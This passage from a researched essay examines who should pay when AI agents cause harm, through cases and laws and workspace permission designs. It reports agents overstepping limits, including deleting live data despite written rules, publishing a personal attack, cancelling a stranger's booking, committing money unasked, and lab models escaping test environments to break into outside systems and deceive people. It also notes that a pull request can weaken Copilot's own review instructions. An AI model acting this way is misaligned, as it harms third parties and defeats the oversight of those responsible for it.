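The project's licence might even protect Ana. Under GitHub's terms, contributions to a licensed repository normally come under that licence, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability for the software. A business that sued over money it lost because of an agent's bad code would face that disclaimer. It is less clear that a licence to use software would excuse someone for deleting another volunteer's work. In practice, the project would restore what it could and remove Ana's access, probably well before anyone spoke to a lawyer.

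### When suing the user is not worth it

An affected person may never find the user. GitHub requires a valid email address, but individuals don't have to give a real name. The user behind MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily but didn't give a name. A claimant can ask a court to make the platform disclose what it knows, but this costs money and may produce only a throwaway email address. Making users pay also gives careless ones a good reason to stay anonymous. Platforms could verify who owns each machine account, but honest hobbyists would then lose some privacy too.

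Other users are easy to find but can't afford to pay for the damage. If a user has $10,000 in savings and their agent destroys $1 million worth of a company's data, the company can recover at most 1 percent of its loss from the user. This also weakens the incentive argument, because a person who can lose only $10,000 has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Insurance could help with this, if users had it.

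The most common problem is probably that the loss is too small to justify a claim. Each of Ana's colleagues lost $720. Suppose bringing a claim takes one of them six hours, valued at the same $60 an hour, and has an even chance of success. The expected recovery is $360 and the time costs $360, so the colleague can expect to gain nothing, even before paying the court fee. Ana's colleagues may also be reluctant to bring a claim against someone they have to go on working with.

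Moffatt won a small sum from Air Canada, but he had access to a low-cost tribunal, a defendant he could easily identify, and a chatbot's promise he could cite. Many people harmed by agents will have none of these. If an agent wastes ten minutes for each of a thousand people, and each loses $10 worth of time, the damage totals $10,000, but none of them will sue over $10.

Someone can accept all of this and still think the user *owes* the money. That is a reasonable position on blame, but it does little to help the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

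### What Ana would owe

The answer for Ana depends on which version of the view applies and whether she has an employer.

| Situation | Who bears the colleagues' $2,160 | Who bears the client's $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: Ana pays for any damage her agent does | Ana | Ana |
| Negligence: Ana was careless and has no employer | Ana, if deleted files count as damaged property | Probably the client |
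| Negligence: Ana was careful and has no employer | The colleagues | The client |
| Ana and her colleagues are salaried employees | The employer, through wages | Probably the employer, under its contract |

If Ana let the agent delete files without keeping a copy or looking at a list of them first, the case for making her pay her colleagues is strong. Either precaution would have taken her a few minutes, and she knew that other people were using the folder. She may escape liability because a file is not a physical object, but that seems like a defect in the law.

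It is harder to say whether Ana should pay the client's $5,000. If she knew about the deadline, she had good reason to be careful that week. If she didn't, the strict rule would charge her $5,000 for a risk she was unaware of, when using the agent had saved her an hour of work. Some people would accept that because the client knew even less about the agent than she did. But a bill of that size would probably deter people, particularly those who couldn't afford it, from using agents for tasks where the benefits easily outweigh the risks.

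If she made a copy and checked the list but still missed the drafts, she could restore them as soon as a colleague complained, and there would be very little left to pay for.

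## The view that the maker of the agent should pay

Ana could have prevented the accident by copying the folder first, but the company that made her agent could also have prevented it by having the agent move files to a recoverable bin instead of deleting them. The company would only have to build this feature once. If it cost $1 million and a million people used the agent, that would be $1 per user, whereas reading a list of files costs Ana $10 every time she tidies a folder.

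The maker is also more likely to discover a problem. Suppose the agent deletes live drafts in one in 10,000 tidying jobs. If Ana had it tidy a folder every week, she could expect this to happen about once in 190 years, so she has almost no chance of learning about the problem from experience. A company whose customers run a million such jobs a week could expect 100 accidents a week, and it should notice the pattern if customers report them.

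The agent's behaviour, including how it treats people other than its user, also depends heavily on choices its makers made before Ana typed anything. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted model laws for US states, argues that the developers of the most powerful models are best placed to prevent harm, because almost nobody else has access to their training data, test results and controls. A large company can also pay a claim that would bankrupt most users, and recover the money through slightly higher prices.

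These arguments make a good case for charging makers for failures that recur across many users. The case is weaker for failures that depend on local facts, since the maker could not have known that this folder held live drafts.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

In California, AB 316 bars both makers and users from arguing in their defense that the agent acted autonomously, but an affected person still needs a legal claim. Product liability is the obvious one, partly because people who never bought the product can usually sue under it.

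Many US courts find that a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) relate this test to a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

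Suppose that keeping deleted files in a bin costs one cent in storage per job and would have prevented the whole $7,160 loss. The precaution is then worth taking if the risk of the accident is above one in 716,000, whereas the threshold for having Ana read a list is one in 716. The legal test for design defects is close to the test for negligence, although product liability has a reputation for being strict. The main difference is that the court examines the product and not how carefully the company behaved.

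Some agents already have safeguards of this kind, which makes it harder for other makers to argue that such safeguards are impractical. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may need approval before it edits files or runs commands, and that OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. Yao wants makers to go further and require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves substantial money or has legal consequences, but accepts that users may get used to these requests and approve them without thinking. A recoverable bin works even when the user isn't paying attention.

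A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk that users would not otherwise understand. This claim looks harder to win, because makers' terms already tell users that agents make mistakes and need supervision. It would be stronger if the maker knew about a specific problem, such as drafts that look like duplicates, and told users only that errors were possible. Ana's colleagues would not need to have seen the warning. They could argue that a proper warning would have led Ana to make a copy, although she might well have dismissed it without reading it.

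### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability law applies only if a court accepts that the agent is a product. Mukherjee and Chang report that US courts often refuse to treat software as one, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas, so the injured person has to prove negligence. In one of the precedents, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a mushroom guide was not a product under this law, although readers who relied on it had become seriously ill.

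That reasoning doesn't fit an agent very well, because the mushroom guide could harm only someone who read it and acted on it, while Ana's agent deleted the files itself. A federal court in Florida moved away from that reasoning in May 2025, when it allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose AI companion had allegedly encouraged a vulnerable user to harm himself. The court distinguished what the chatbot expressed from how the company had designed it. Mukherjee and Chang caution that the ruling may not extend to agents that only carry out tasks, because it concerned design features that made the chatbot seem human.

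In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Affected people would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has not settled what reasonable care involves. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks the difficulty of seeing inside a model is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something went wrong without examining the software. A court could perhaps reason the same way about an agent that deletes three people's current work after its user asked it to tidy up.

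### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Axios expects the directive to make claims over defective commercial AI software easier. Courts will be able to order a maker to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, to presume a defect.

The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. If a company substantially changes an existing agent through an update after that date, the updated version can count as a new product.

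The directive compensates individuals for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data they use for professional purposes, so Ana's colleagues cannot claim for their work data. Its preamble extends the exclusion to data used only partly for work. The client cannot claim either, because the directive does not compensate companies and a purely financial loss is not enough by itself. If Ana's agent had deleted photographs from a folder she shared with her sisters, the sisters might have a claim for the cost of recovering them. Volunteers on a free software project might also argue that their files were not professional.

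The directive would also do little in most of the recorded cases. Shambaugh lost time and some of his reputation, the gym customer lost a place in a queue, and the car rental firms are businesses.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect volunteers who publish an agent program without charging for it or making money from users' data. A company that builds the same code into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it.

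### Proposals in the United States

A proposal in Congress would hold the maker liable more directly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The act's main purpose is to regulate the most advanced models, including through government testing before deployment.

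The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties for violations but not compensation for victims, and adds that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. The current Congress ends in early January, so they will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

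Ana's accident was unintended, and her colleagues are third parties, but the agent may not have acted "against" them when it deleted files that Ana had every right to delete. The client would also want to know whether the liability extends to financial loss. If it does, the SAFE AI Act could help Ana's colleagues and the client more than the European directive, but only if the model inside her agent was advanced enough for the Act to cover it.

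Other members of Congress have proposed narrower laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the people or firms that put an AI system to use. Both sections refer to "harm to business or consumer", which sounds broad enough to include Ana's client. A draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn uses the same headings.

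A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes furthest, as it would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable. It would allow class actions, which could help when many people each lose too little to sue alone. It would also void contracts that make other people cover such a developer's liability. If Ana used Anthropic's agent, she agreed to such a clause when she accepted the company's consumer terms. But no state has to adopt a model bill, and this one is a campaign group's opening proposal.

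### Dividing the fault between user and maker

None of these proposals fully settles what to do when Ana and the maker were both careless. Yao suggests that courts use the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find the step that caused the harm, then compare the relationship at that step with a familiar one between people.

| At the harmful step | Human comparison | Who mainly answers for it |
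|---|---|---|
| The user controlled each action | A person using a tool | The user, unless the tool was defective |
| The user set the goal and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it | A client and an independent contractor | The maker or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the method |
| The agent gave advice and a person acted on it | A professional and a consultant | Depends on whether the agent made its uncertainty clear |
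| The agent pursued an aim nobody had given it | An employee off on business of their own | The maker |

Sebastian Heyneman, for example, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Yao treats the agent here like a contractor who chose how to do the job. Wanting access to Davos didn't authorise the agent to commit Heyneman to a five-figure payment, so the maker may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent a general power to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

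Liability for the attack on Shambaugh is harder to assign because the attack passed through several stages. The anonymous user first gave MJ Rathbun a goal and left the methods to the agent, as a client does with a contractor. The agent then responded to a rejected pull request with a personal attack. Yao sees this as the agent moving towards an aim of its own, which shifts responsibility to the maker. Finally, the agent published the attack without anyone reviewing it. Yao would hold the maker or deployer primarily liable if the system allowed this without suitable permissions or checks. The user's share would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

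This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the contractor comparison seems too generous to users. Someone harmed by a contractor can usually sue the contractor, whereas an agent has no money and no legal existence. A client can also be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable contractor, and the same might apply to the user who called an agent a "scientific programming God" and then stopped reading its posts.

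Mukherjee and Chang start from the worry that everyone involved will blame the agent's independence. They imagine a user asking an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software.

They propose treating the agent's features as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it was built or told to pursue help show what those people intended. Its predictions help show what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards help show whether they took enough care. A court would then work out how the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user each contributed.

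Their article predates the gym case, but its method can be applied to the case. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers designed the agent to cancel strangers' bookings, so there is little evidence of bad intent. The agent recognised that the booking system did not check who was cancelling. If its log shows that it expected its test to remove a real customer, that would support a finding that the harm was foreseeable. The agent apparently did not pause before changing somebody else's booking, which suggests inadequate safeguards. Andrew's share of responsibility would depend largely on whether he had already asked to move up the list, and the booking company would be responsible for the missing check.

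Foreseeability is the weakest step in the argument. The agent made its prediction during Andrew's session and Anthropic did not read it beforehand, so at most the prediction shows that Anthropic could have built in a stop that such predictions would trigger. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should be responsible for knowing the risks described in their training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet describes nearly every risk, so without some limit a developer would be treated as having foreseen nearly everything. They leave the courts to set that limit.

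Both methods depend on records, which gives makers a reason to keep fewer. Yao proposes counting missing or unreliable logs against whoever controlled the logging. That works against a company that runs the agent on its own servers, but less well with OpenClaw, which runs on the user's machine.

### Break-ins during laboratory tests

In summer 2026 several AI agents broke into outside systems or deceived real people during security tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the first disclosures. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and spent about four and a half days in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a benchmark. Anthropic had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and its models got into three organisations' systems. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent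 invented supporters for its work and tried to persuade real people to run malicious code.

These incidents drew much more attention to the question of liability. Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

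These incidents are less relevant to Ana's case because OpenAI and Anthropic had made the models and were also responsible for the tests, so there was no ordinary user to share the blame. Lowenstein Sandler stresses that none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use, and that the tests involved reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. The British test is the closest to the case of an individual's agent, because the institute was using other companies' models. But the institute had switched off some of those companies' safeguards to see what the models could do, so it would be odd to make the companies pay the full cost.

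### When users change the agent

Ordinary users can change their agents too. A maker can often defend against a product liability claim by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale in a way the maker could not have expected. MJ Rathbun's makers might point to its personality file as such a change.

This defence shouldn't succeed merely because the user wrote something in the file. OpenClaw's developers created the file for users to edit, and they could expect some users to ask for a blunt or stubborn agent. The defence is more convincing if the user removed a safeguard after a clear warning about what it was for.

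Yao takes a similar position on settings that let an agent work without asking. An informed choice to turn one on can increase the user's share of the fault. But permission to send replies doesn't cover inventing accusations about a third party, and Yao would still call the design defective if the system had no further check on them. On this view, "you respond, dont ask me" counts against MJ Rathbun's user but doesn't excuse everyone else.

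### Several makers, some of them volunteers

An agent often has more than one maker. Andrew's agent, for example, combined OpenClaw's software with Anthropic's model. The model's developer can say the harness should have blocked the command, while the harness's developer can say the model should never have written it.

Courts have long dealt with this sort of dispute. Where the law makes several wrongdoers jointly and severally liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Lior thinks the leading laboratories should often bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. The risk is that the richest company ends up paying for other people's mistakes. The Institute for Law & AI has warned Congress that existing liability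 law may sometimes penalise the wrong actors when AI causes harm.

Volunteers are a bigger difficulty for this view. Someone who shares an agent program for free has no sales revenue to pay claims with, and may never learn how people use the program. Making volunteers liable would mostly lead them to stop sharing. The European exemption therefore seems reasonable, particularly when the program runs on a commercial model whose developer can still be sued. But if a user runs a free program with a free model on their own computer, and neither has a commercial supplier, the user may be the only person left to pay.

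### What it would cost

Makers would pass at least some of the cost on to their customers. If one tidying job in 10,000 causes a $7,160 loss, the average loss is about 72 cents a job. A user who runs 20 such jobs a month would pay another $14.32 a month, which is a lot on top of a $20 subscription. If the rate is one in a million, the increase is about 14 cents a month. There are no good public figures for the rate, so it is too early to predict confidently that liability would ruin the industry or that it would hardly affect it.

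Most of this cost exists without liability, and Ana's colleagues and client already bear it. A higher price would at least show users what the agent really costs.

A better objection is that careful users would pay for careless ones. If the maker covers every accident and charges everyone the same, Ana has less reason to make a copy. The maker might also restrict what agents can do, which would frustrate people who had already taken precautions. Both effects are reasons for Ana to keep some liability.

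Strict liability could also expose the maker to very large claims. One faulty update could cause the same accident in 10,000 folders at once, with losses of $71.6 million. A big company might survive that, but a small one probably wouldn't, so the rule could leave the market to a few large firms.

Some legislators would rather protect developers. The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate in June 2025, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). VentureBeat describes the bill as offering limited liability in return for transparency, aimed at AI that people use in high-stakes professions. Limiting liability makes some sense when a doctor or lawyer checks the output before anyone relies on it, but much less when an agent acts before anyone has checked.

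Supporters of the AI LEAD Act argue that clear liability rules would help innovation. According to the Act's findings, reproduced by congress.wiki, product liability can give developers the certainty they need to continue innovating. Clear rules probably would help, but a company can still find a clear rule too expensive.

### Ana's claim against the maker

Any claim against the maker would come from Ana's colleagues or the client. Whether the maker has to pay should depend mostly on what the agent did by default.

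If the agent permanently deleted the files without showing Ana a list or keeping a copy, its maker should pay most of the colleagues' $2,160 loss. Deleting the wrong file is about the most predictable mistake a tidying agent can make, and software has long used recoverable bins to guard against it. Ana should still pay something, because she knew other people were using the folder. If a court put 60 percent of the fault on the maker, the maker would owe $1,296 and Ana $864.

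If the agent kept deleted files in a bin and Ana turned that feature off after a clear warning, most of the responsibility moves to her. If she had left it on, her colleagues could have recovered their drafts within minutes and the client would probably have met its deadline.

Charging the client's $5,000 loss to the maker is easier than charging it to Ana, because a company can spread the loss over a million customers. But the maker knew nothing about the deadline, and a duty to cover every missed deadline would be almost impossible to price. Under current law, the client would probably recover nothing from the maker, and the colleagues would again face the argument over whether deleted files are damaged property.

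## The view that whoever controls the workspace should prevent the harm

Whoever set up the project folder decided who could delete files in it, choosing from the options that the storage company offered. Neither Ana nor the maker of her agent made that decision. Some people would therefore expect the workspace owner and the platform (the company whose software hosts the workspace) to prevent accidents like hers. An agent can change shared work only through software that they control, so they can often stop the harm more easily than anyone else.

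A recoverable bin built by the maker of Ana's agent protects the folder only from that agent. If her three colleagues use agents from three other companies, each of those companies has to build a bin too. A bin in the folder itself covers all four agents. It also covers people who delete files by hand, which is how *The Challenge Sverige* lost its edit, according to TV4. If storing the folder's deleted files costs $1 a year, the bin is worth having whenever the yearly risk of a $7,160 accident is above one in 7,160.

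A limit in the workspace is also more reliable than an instruction to the agent. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, had given its agent written safety rules, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Crane argues in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that such rules are only advice to the model, so the systems that carry out its commands have to enforce them. Teams that use Linear, a task-tracking service, can write guidance for agents, but how an agent applies it depends on the integration, according to Linear's *Agent platform*.

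The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in *Beyond shared responsibility* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that any accountability scheme for agents must settle who may act, who can stop an agent, who can show afterwards what it did, and who bears the cost. Owners and platforms decide what each account can do, can usually suspend it, and hold many of the records. That is a good reason to expect them to take precautions, but it doesn't follow that they should pay for every accident, including those that no reasonable setting would have prevented.

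### Whose rights the agent uses

Workspaces set an agent's permissions in different ways. An agent that acts on its user's behalf can do everything the user may do, or whatever part of that the user has approved. An agent with its own account can do everything that account may do, whoever is asking. Some systems allow only actions that are permitted to both the user and the agent's account.

Suppose Ana can edit eight folders, including the project folder. An administrator has given the agent an account that can edit the project folder and a finance folder that Ana can't open.

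| Source of the agent's rights | What it can change when Ana asks |
|---|---|
| Ana (*U*) | All eight of her folders |
| The agent's own account (*A*) | The project folder and the finance folder |
| The overlap (*U* ∩ *A*) | The project folder |

When an agent inherits its user's rights, nobody can use it to reach anything they couldn't already reach. Microsoft says such an agent works as if the user were driving it. But the agent can also reach the seven folders that have nothing to do with the task, so it can tidy the wrong one if it misunderstands which folder Ana meant.

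Anthropic chose separate accounts for Claude Tag, which puts its Claude model in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons. Several people in a channel may direct the agent at once, so no single person's permissions are the right ones, and the agent may still be working after the person who gave it the task has logged off.

A separate account can give an agent much less access than a person has, but it can also let people do things they have no right to do themselves. Notion, an app for shared documents and databases, gives the example of a finance team that builds an agent called BudgetBot and lets it read private budget pages. Department heads who can't open those pages can ask BudgetBot what is in them. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, if the agent also has editing rights, the department heads can tell it to change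 the pages. Someone who has been removed from a private page can also still find out what it contains if they can use an agent that reads it.

Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user hold avoids this problem. Microsoft does this for agents in Business Central, its business-management software, and Anthropic plans to offer a similar check in Claude Tag. But the limit would make BudgetBot less useful, because the finance team built it so that other departments could get answers from pages they can't open.

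Separate accounts also tend to gain access over time. Microsoft says delegated access in Microsoft 365 lasts only for the request, while an agent with its own user identity has "persistent, accumulative access". Administrators can add such an agent to groups, and it inherits the groups' permissions. An account that started with narrow access could therefore end up with broad access without anyone having decided that it should. Microsoft's system also lets several agents share a "blueprint" that holds their login credentials. Someone who stole those credentials might be able to affect all of the agents, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out.

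### Why an access list can't describe the task

An access list records which accounts may do what to which resources. An entry for Ana's agent might be "project folder: can edit". Ana asked for something much narrower. She wanted the agent to remove duplicates and leave the live drafts alone. Limiting the agent to actions that both it and Ana are permitted to take would still let it delete those drafts, since both may edit the folder.

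More detailed permissions help somewhat. OpenFGA, an open-source project for building access controls, recommends giving agents standing permissions that limit what they can do in general. OpenFGA's *Agents as principals* explains that software can then narrow these permissions for each task. For example, Ana's agent might get permission to delete 12 named files during the next ten minutes.

But somebody has to name the 12 files, and that was the work Ana wanted the agent to do. If the agent draws up the list, it will include the same drafts that it mistook for duplicates, and a person will have to spot them. Permissions for a single task should work well when the instruction identifies the record, as in "correct the address on invoice 4417", but they work much less well for an instruction like "tidy the folder".

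### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub has one of the more detailed sets of rules for an agent in a shared workspace, and it can enforce them itself because it runs both the agent and the workspace. The agent, Copilot cloud agent, takes a task, works on it in the background and proposes changes to the code.

Copilot responds only to people with write access, meaning those who are already allowed to change the repository. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* describes a change that requires one of them to mention the agent by name in a pull request comment before it responds. The write-access rule matters most in public projects, where anyone can comment. Without it, a stranger could direct the agent to change code they have no permission to change.

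The agent also works away from the main version of the code, on a branch, which is a parallel version of the repository where changes don't affect everyone else. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, Copilot can create and change only branches whose names begin with "copilot/". It can make only simple pushes, which should rule out the force pushes that overwrite other people's work, and it can change only the repository that the task belongs to.

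GitHub later loosened the branch rule. Since July 2026, people who assign Copilot work through Linear have been able to choose which branch it commits to, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026). Users can also have Copilot commit a reviewer's suggestions directly to an existing pull request. Any protections the owner has placed on a branch still apply, so an owner who cares about the main branch should protect it rather than rely on the agent's naming rule.

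Copilot submits its work as a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready. Many repositories have workflows, scripts that test or publish code automatically when it changes. Workflows may have access to passwords, so by default they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person with write access approves the run. Owners can turn this safeguard off.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot to write a change can't count their own approval towards the number a repository requires. Suppose a repository requires one approval before a merge. If Ana writes a change herself, a colleague has to approve it, so two people have seen it. If she asked Copilot to write it and her own approval counted, only one person would have seen it. The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

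Another gap, which Microsoft lists as a known limitation, is that the agent doesn't honour "content exclusions", so it can read and update files that an owner has excluded from Copilot. Companies on GitHub's business plans have to turn the agent on, but individual subscribers have it on by default and can use it in any repository whose owner hasn't opted out.

Most of these rules cover only GitHub's own agent. GitHub now runs the same automatic scan for security flaws, risky dependencies and exposed passwords on code from other companies' agents that work inside GitHub, such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). The scan might catch a leaked password, but it probably wouldn't flag a change that cleanly removes a feature a colleague still needs. Only the token's limits and the repository's general rules restrict an agent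 that runs on someone's laptop with a personal token.

### Letting Copilot approve changes

In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number required for a pull request, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains. Previously, Copilot's reviews only left comments, and a person still had to approve. The option is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval lapses if someone then adds new commits.

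GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. If none exists, Ana could ask Copilot to write a change, Copilot could approve it, and the code could reach the main branch without a second person seeing it. The rule against counting Ana's approval would still apply, but it would no longer guarantee that two people had seen the code.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how often Copilot misses the same mistakes as the code's author. Suppose a coding agent's own checks and the reviewer each miss one bad change in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad change in 25 gets past both. But if the same kind of model does both jobs and misses the same mistakes, the figure could be close to one in five, and the review would add very little.

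A more specific weakness is that a pull request can change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Owners can put review instructions for Copilot in files in the repository. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the version of those files in the proposed change, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. An agent whose pull request weakens the instructions may therefore get a weaker review of that same pull request.

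Owners can guard against this. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires a named team to approve changes to particular files, such as a data team for anything that alters a database. An owner could require a human team to approve changes to the instruction files and let Copilot approve only corrections to the documentation, where a missed typo is easy to fix.

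### Documents, messages and tasks

GitHub's protections rely on people reviewing a change before it takes effect. In most document and messaging software, edits take effect immediately, so protection depends more on who can keep an agent out and which of its changes they can undo.

Notion has two kinds of agent. Its personal agent has the same permissions as its user, and its Slack posts appear to come from that user. A Custom Agent has its own permissions and can run on a schedule. It appears in a page's share menu like a person, and anyone with Full Access to the page can remove it, according to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*. Ana's colleagues with Full Access could therefore keep her Custom Agent off their pages, but couldn't keep out her personal agent without also restricting Ana.

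They might have trouble finding out what either agent had done. Notion logs every run of a Custom Agent, but only people with Full Access to the *agent* can see the log, according to Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* The owner of a damaged page might be able to remove the agent but not read why it made the edit. Notion's personal agent can write a plan for approval before it edits anything, but it asks for approval from its own user, not from the people whose pages it will change.

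Google Workspace lets people build automated "flows" in a tool called Studio. A flow runs in the background with only the permissions its user approved, even when that user isn't signed in. Administrators can remove a single permission or pause the flow, which also stops any run in progress. Since August 2026, new flows have acted under their own names, with the owner's details attached, according to Google (2026).

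In Microsoft 365, users consent to delegated access, and administrators approve permissions for agents that act independently. Agents with their own access still need a human manager or sponsor who is responsible for them.

In Slack, Claude Tag has a separate identity for each private channel, while public channels share one. By default, anyone in a channel can give Claude instructions. Administrators can turn Claude off in particular channels or match its access to that of the channel's least privileged member. Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most from Claude give it broad access at first and reduce it later. That may well be true, but Anthropic sells the product, and a cautious owner would start with narrow access and expand it later.

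Linear gives each agent its own user account and token, and an administrator chooses which teams it can work with. Agents can't sign in to the app or manage users. When someone delegates a task to an agent, a human assignee remains responsible for the work.

| Agent | Whose rights it uses | Who can keep it out | What people can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion's personal agent | Its user's | Co-users, but only by restricting the user too | Page edits, from earlier versions |
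| Notion Custom Agent | Its own | Anyone with Full Access to the page | Page edits, from earlier versions |
| Google Workspace flow | Those its user approved | Administrators | Pausing stops further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones |
| Microsoft 365 agent | Its user's or its own | Administrators, or the user who consented | Depends on the app; Copilot Pages keep earlier versions |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Its own, by channel | Administrators | Revoking its identity ends access but doesn't reverse earlier actions |
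| Linear agent | Its own, for chosen teams | Administrators; people can also take it off a task | The delegation of the task |

If an agent damages a page while a colleague is working on it, restoring the last good version may also remove the colleague's work. Notion saves a version every ten minutes during editing and again two minutes after editing stops, according to *Version history*, a guide to Notion on a McGill University site. Notion also keeps a version history for each Custom Agent, but this restores the agent's settings, not the pages the agent has edited.

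### How one token or missing check spreads an error

The PocketOS and gym cases both involved a weakness in the workspace. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Crane writes that the agent was working in a test environment when it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete the company's live data.

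Railway disputes one of Crane's complaints, that its tokens couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment within it. PocketOS had used the broadest kind, but Railway concedes that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

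Railway is right that a suitable limit existed, because a token limited to the test environment should have kept the agent away from the live data. Crane still has a point, because all of Railway's limits concern where a token works. He wanted a token that could only change web addresses, and the types Railway lists don't seem to include one.

The missing undo was at least as important. A person who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume immediately. Railway closed this gap within days, as its *Undoable deletes* (2026) describes. It also recovered the database, which early reports had left uncertain. By then the rental firms had spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings by hand. Railway kept separate disaster backups, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane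 whether recovery was possible.

Forty-eight hours is also rather short. The agent deleted the PocketOS data on a Friday afternoon. If a company closed at five that day and didn't notice the problem until Monday morning, the window would have expired on Sunday. A week would cost more in storage but cover most weekends and holidays.

The gym case was simpler, because the booking system only needed to check who was cancelling. A narrower token would not have helped, since the agent needed only an ordinary customer's access. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical in talks about AI. The flaw would have been a problem without AI too, because any customer with some technical skill could have used it. Few would have bothered to look for it over a gym class, but an agent can look with almost no effort from its user.

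In both cases, the platform could have protected all its customers with one change. That supports giving it a large share of the responsibility, though Crane's company also chose to keep a powerful token where an agent could find it.

### Agents that use ordinary logins

Many of these controls work only if the workspace can detect that a user is an agent. If Ana's agent uses her browser, the workspace records its actions as Ana's. An owner can limit every registered agent and still be exposed to agents that people run through their own accounts.

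Pricing can lead teams to use one person's agent for shared work. In *Linear assign somebody else's agent*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user wanted one agent that the whole team could give tasks to. The reply said that Cursor's cloud agents always belong to one person's account, and that shared service accounts were available only on the Enterprise plan. A small team that wants the more responsible setup, a shared service account, may have to pay more for it.

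The best answer is to rely on controls that apply to everyone. A recoverable bin or a protected branch works the same way whether the command comes from Ana, her agent or a stranger who has stolen her password. But some general controls slow people down. If the owner of Ana's folder required a colleague's approval for every deletion, and this took each of the four people five minutes a week, the total over 50 weeks would be about 17 hours. That time would cost about $1,000, compared with $1 for the bin. The approvals would cost more than they save unless the yearly risk of the accident were above about one in seven.

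### Too many approvals

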